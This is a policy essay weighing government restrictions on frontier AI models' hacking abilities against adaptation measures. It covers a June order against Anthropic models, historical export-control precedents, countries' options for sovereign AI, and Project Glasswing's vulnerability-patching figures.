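The argument is stronger for biology than for software. A software firm can often release a patch within weeks, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, make and distribute. A delay of a few months would give enough time to release many patches, but only to begin work on a vaccine.

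### The case for adapting instead

Toner accepts the danger but rejects the conclusion, because costs fall so fast that a task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

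She would treat the months before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use that time to help power and water companies prepare, get the best models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a large attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

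Toner also supports keeping the newest models private for a while, since this lengthens the buffer. She disagrees much less with people who want a delay than with those who want a permanent barrier. She admits that her approach could fail, for instance if somebody found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a barrier is a single point of failure, and that one discovery that made training much cheaper could break it. They say better patching, rewards for people who report flaws, and regular security tests of hospitals and schools would help wherever an attack came from.

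They require stronger justification for government action that anticipates harm, burdens people who didn't cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order did all three. It came before any known harm, burdened Anthropic and its customers rather than criminals, and was issued by private letter.

Like Carlini and colleagues, they point to fuzzers, which became defensive tools without a ban. They concede that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds knocking major shopping sites offline. They also concede that their proposal's biggest weakness is its reliance on the federal government, which is bad at work that needs many agencies and a budget. Officials can take a model offline with one letter, but updating the computers in thousands of hospitals requires that kind of work. The Stimson Center notes that while officials were tightening control over models, the administration proposed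 cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget.

Both sides can use the same arithmetic. If defenders repair r flaws a day and a restriction holds attackers back for d days, they repair

F = r × d

flaws in time. At three a day, a 200-day delay covers 600 flaws. Doubling the delay would cover 1,200, and so would doubling the rate of repair. The dispute is therefore partly about which is easier to double. Another 200 days would need the cooperation of Chinese developers who publish their weights, while faster repair mostly needs money and staff, so faster repair looks like the better bet. But with no delay at all, the result is zero however quickly people work.

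### Encryption, hacking tools and chips

Governments have tried to restrict dual-use technology before. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and limited its export, so American firms sold foreigners weaker versions, including web browsers with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, a French student found a key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

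US export controls on encryption failed because the code was short and easy to copy. Researchers published it, volunteers copied it, and protesters wore it on T-shirts. The government opened a criminal investigation into one programmer who had released encryption software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it had dismantled most of the controls by 2000. But the controls were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys once required for exported software.

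This comparison works well for open-weight models, which people can also copy at almost no cost, but poorly for Fable 5, whose weights stay on the servers that run it. Knowledge of how to train such a model is in between, because researchers publish part of it and take the rest with them when they change jobs.

Governments next tried to control hacking tools. In December 2013, the roughly 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control exports of products that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015, security researchers objected that the wording also covered their ordinary work, such as sending a foreign colleague the details of a flaw.

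The department never adopted that draft. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the June order, advised the American side in the talks that led to this change. The United States didn't issue its own rules until 2021. In the meantime, spyware companies kept finding government customers, and some of the best-known of these companies are in Israel, which isn't a member.

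The Wassenaar dispute resembles the June order more than the fight over encryption does, because in both cases a rule meant for attackers also restricted defenders who need the same tools. But an exemption for defenders is easier to enforce with a hosted model, because Anthropic can watch for misuse and close the account, while a spyware company may never learn what its customer did with the product.

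Chips are the hardest of these things to copy. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were in force. They suggest that the controls may have sped this up by pushing China to build its own, cheaper industry.

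That last claim is hard to test, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy any chip they wanted. The controls have probably limited China's AI computing power, as the United States has about seven times as much. But Chinese policy also contributes to the gap. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that when the United States allowed limited sales of H200 chips, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese labs from buying them, to help domestic chipmakers.

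Toner's distinction explains the mixed record. Chip controls can reduce the number of groups able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop somebody from running a finished model on eight chips. A control on a hosted model takes effect within hours and leaves the customer with nothing to use, whereas a firm that has already bought chips keeps them. But a software firm might replace a hosted model in an afternoon, while a country needs many years to replace a supplier of advanced chips.

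### What did the June order cost?

Foreign firms that used the two models through large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses stopped mid-task. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the cybersecurity experts who asked the government to reverse the order. Their letter had over 40 signatories by the first Sunday. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Moussouris, who signed the letter, called on the government to restore defenders' access, including within Project Glasswing.

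They were probably right that the order hurt defenders more than criminals. A criminal could switch to an open-weight model or keep using whatever already worked, while a bank had to obey the order. The direct damage was probably small, though, because Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, defenders still had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and they already knew of more flaws than they could fix. An order that lasted a year would have been much more harmful.

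Competitors took advantage of the order. The day after it, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the model would have come out anyway.

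They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. These figures are weak evidence of the order's effect because they compare a share of all traffic with a share among the top models, and the period includes about a year and a half before the order. They also leave out customers who go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI.

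Counting tokens also overstates cheap models' share of spending. If a firm spends $100 on a model that charges $1 per million tokens and $100 on one that charges $10, the cheaper model gets 91% of the tokens but half the money. Even so, Chinese models have clearly become popular with developers who shop around. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but an advertisement or a minister's stated concern is weaker evidence of it than a cancelled contract.

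### What can other countries build for themselves?

Froman describes the choice for other countries as one between American models that they could lose at any time and open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind. Woodward and Rogoyski ask whether a country could avoid the choice by building its own. Almost none could train a frontier model, but many could run and adapt somebody else's:

| What a country could pay for | Rough cost | Problem it addresses |
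|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion per model | Dependence on foreign developers |
| Computers at home to run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign service |
| An open-weight model adapted to a national language | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the big developers |
| Experts to test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge what a model can do |

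The figure for training excludes the cost of the computers. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and uses 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, uses about five megawatts. Even the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

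Running a good open-weight model is far cheaper. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. These would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the prices implied by that cluster, although a government with many users would need several sets. Such a model can sort through security logs, review code and help decide which patches to install first. It would be less useful against an attacker with a newer model, so Woodward and Rogoyski treat it as a minimum, not a substitute for a frontier model.

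They compare limits on access to AI models with US control of satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The comparison is closer than the one with encryption, because the owner of GPS can also switch it off. But a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a frontier model falls behind within months, so an AI equivalent of Galileo would need rebuilding almost continuously.

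They advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, to keep the weights of an open model on domestic computers, and to test regularly that they can switch. Storing the weights matters because open models could become harder to get. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued in a public statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign it and were arguing the other side in Washington that week. Both groups had a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

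### Who got into Project Glasswing?

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else, is a compromise between restriction and open release. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic didn't name, got access. teiss' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported that Morgan Stanley and Bank of America had the model too.

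Europe mostly had to wait for access. In April, POLITICO spoke to officials at eight European national cybersecurity agencies and found that only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission still had no access at the end of the month, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). The White House also restricted access, spending several weeks blocking a proposal to add about 70 organisations, The Next Web reported.

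According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the larger expansion in June added roughly 150 partners from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Choosing partners by how many people depend on their software makes sense, because it protects people outside the programme. A German hospital benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, whether or not any German agency has the model. The programme helps the hospital much less if the flaw is in a records system that only German hospitals use.

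### What did the partners repair?

Companies fixed many flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product that scans a company's own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the weaker Opus 4.7.

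Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic used its models to scan it and sent the results to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
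| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages are not strictly sequential, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. Some of these will be false alarms that need no patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company had recently removed many duplicates, which lowered the total number of reports.

Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, copied figures from the same dashboard showing that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, patching the existing backlog alone would take almost four years.

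Claude Security's customers patched about 100 flaws a day. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows how serious those flaws were or how many firms took part, but it suggests that AI speeds up repair when the code's owners also control the fix. An open-source maintainer has to read a stranger's report, decide whether to believe it and find spare time to fix the flaw. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

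Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was odd so few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a firm that sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

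Describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold the details. For each finding, it publishes a hash in its ledger, which is a string of characters that a program calculates from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing a single letter of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later releases the details, outsiders can therefore check that it hasn't rewritten them. They can't tell from the hash whether the flaw was real or serious.

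If maintainers' ratings are the better guide, many of the 4,458 flaws in the backlog are minor. Early access has helped get at least one serious flaw fixed. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a software library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, but device owners still have to install the patch, and many home routers and cameras rarely get updates.

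The advantage from Mythos Preview's early access was running out by November, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build Firefox exploits too. Glasswing gave large companies enough time to fix much of their own software, but the open-source projects would have needed much faster repairs, a much longer delay, or both.

Money was part of the problem. Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source groups, far less than the value of its credits for using the model. The credits can be used to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay maintainers to review the patches. Small hospitals, schools and local governments are also short of people to do the work. A patch does little for a small hospital that has no one to install it, even if a Glasswing partner wrote it months before attackers had the model. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want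 experts to test these organizations' systems and help fix the flaws they find.
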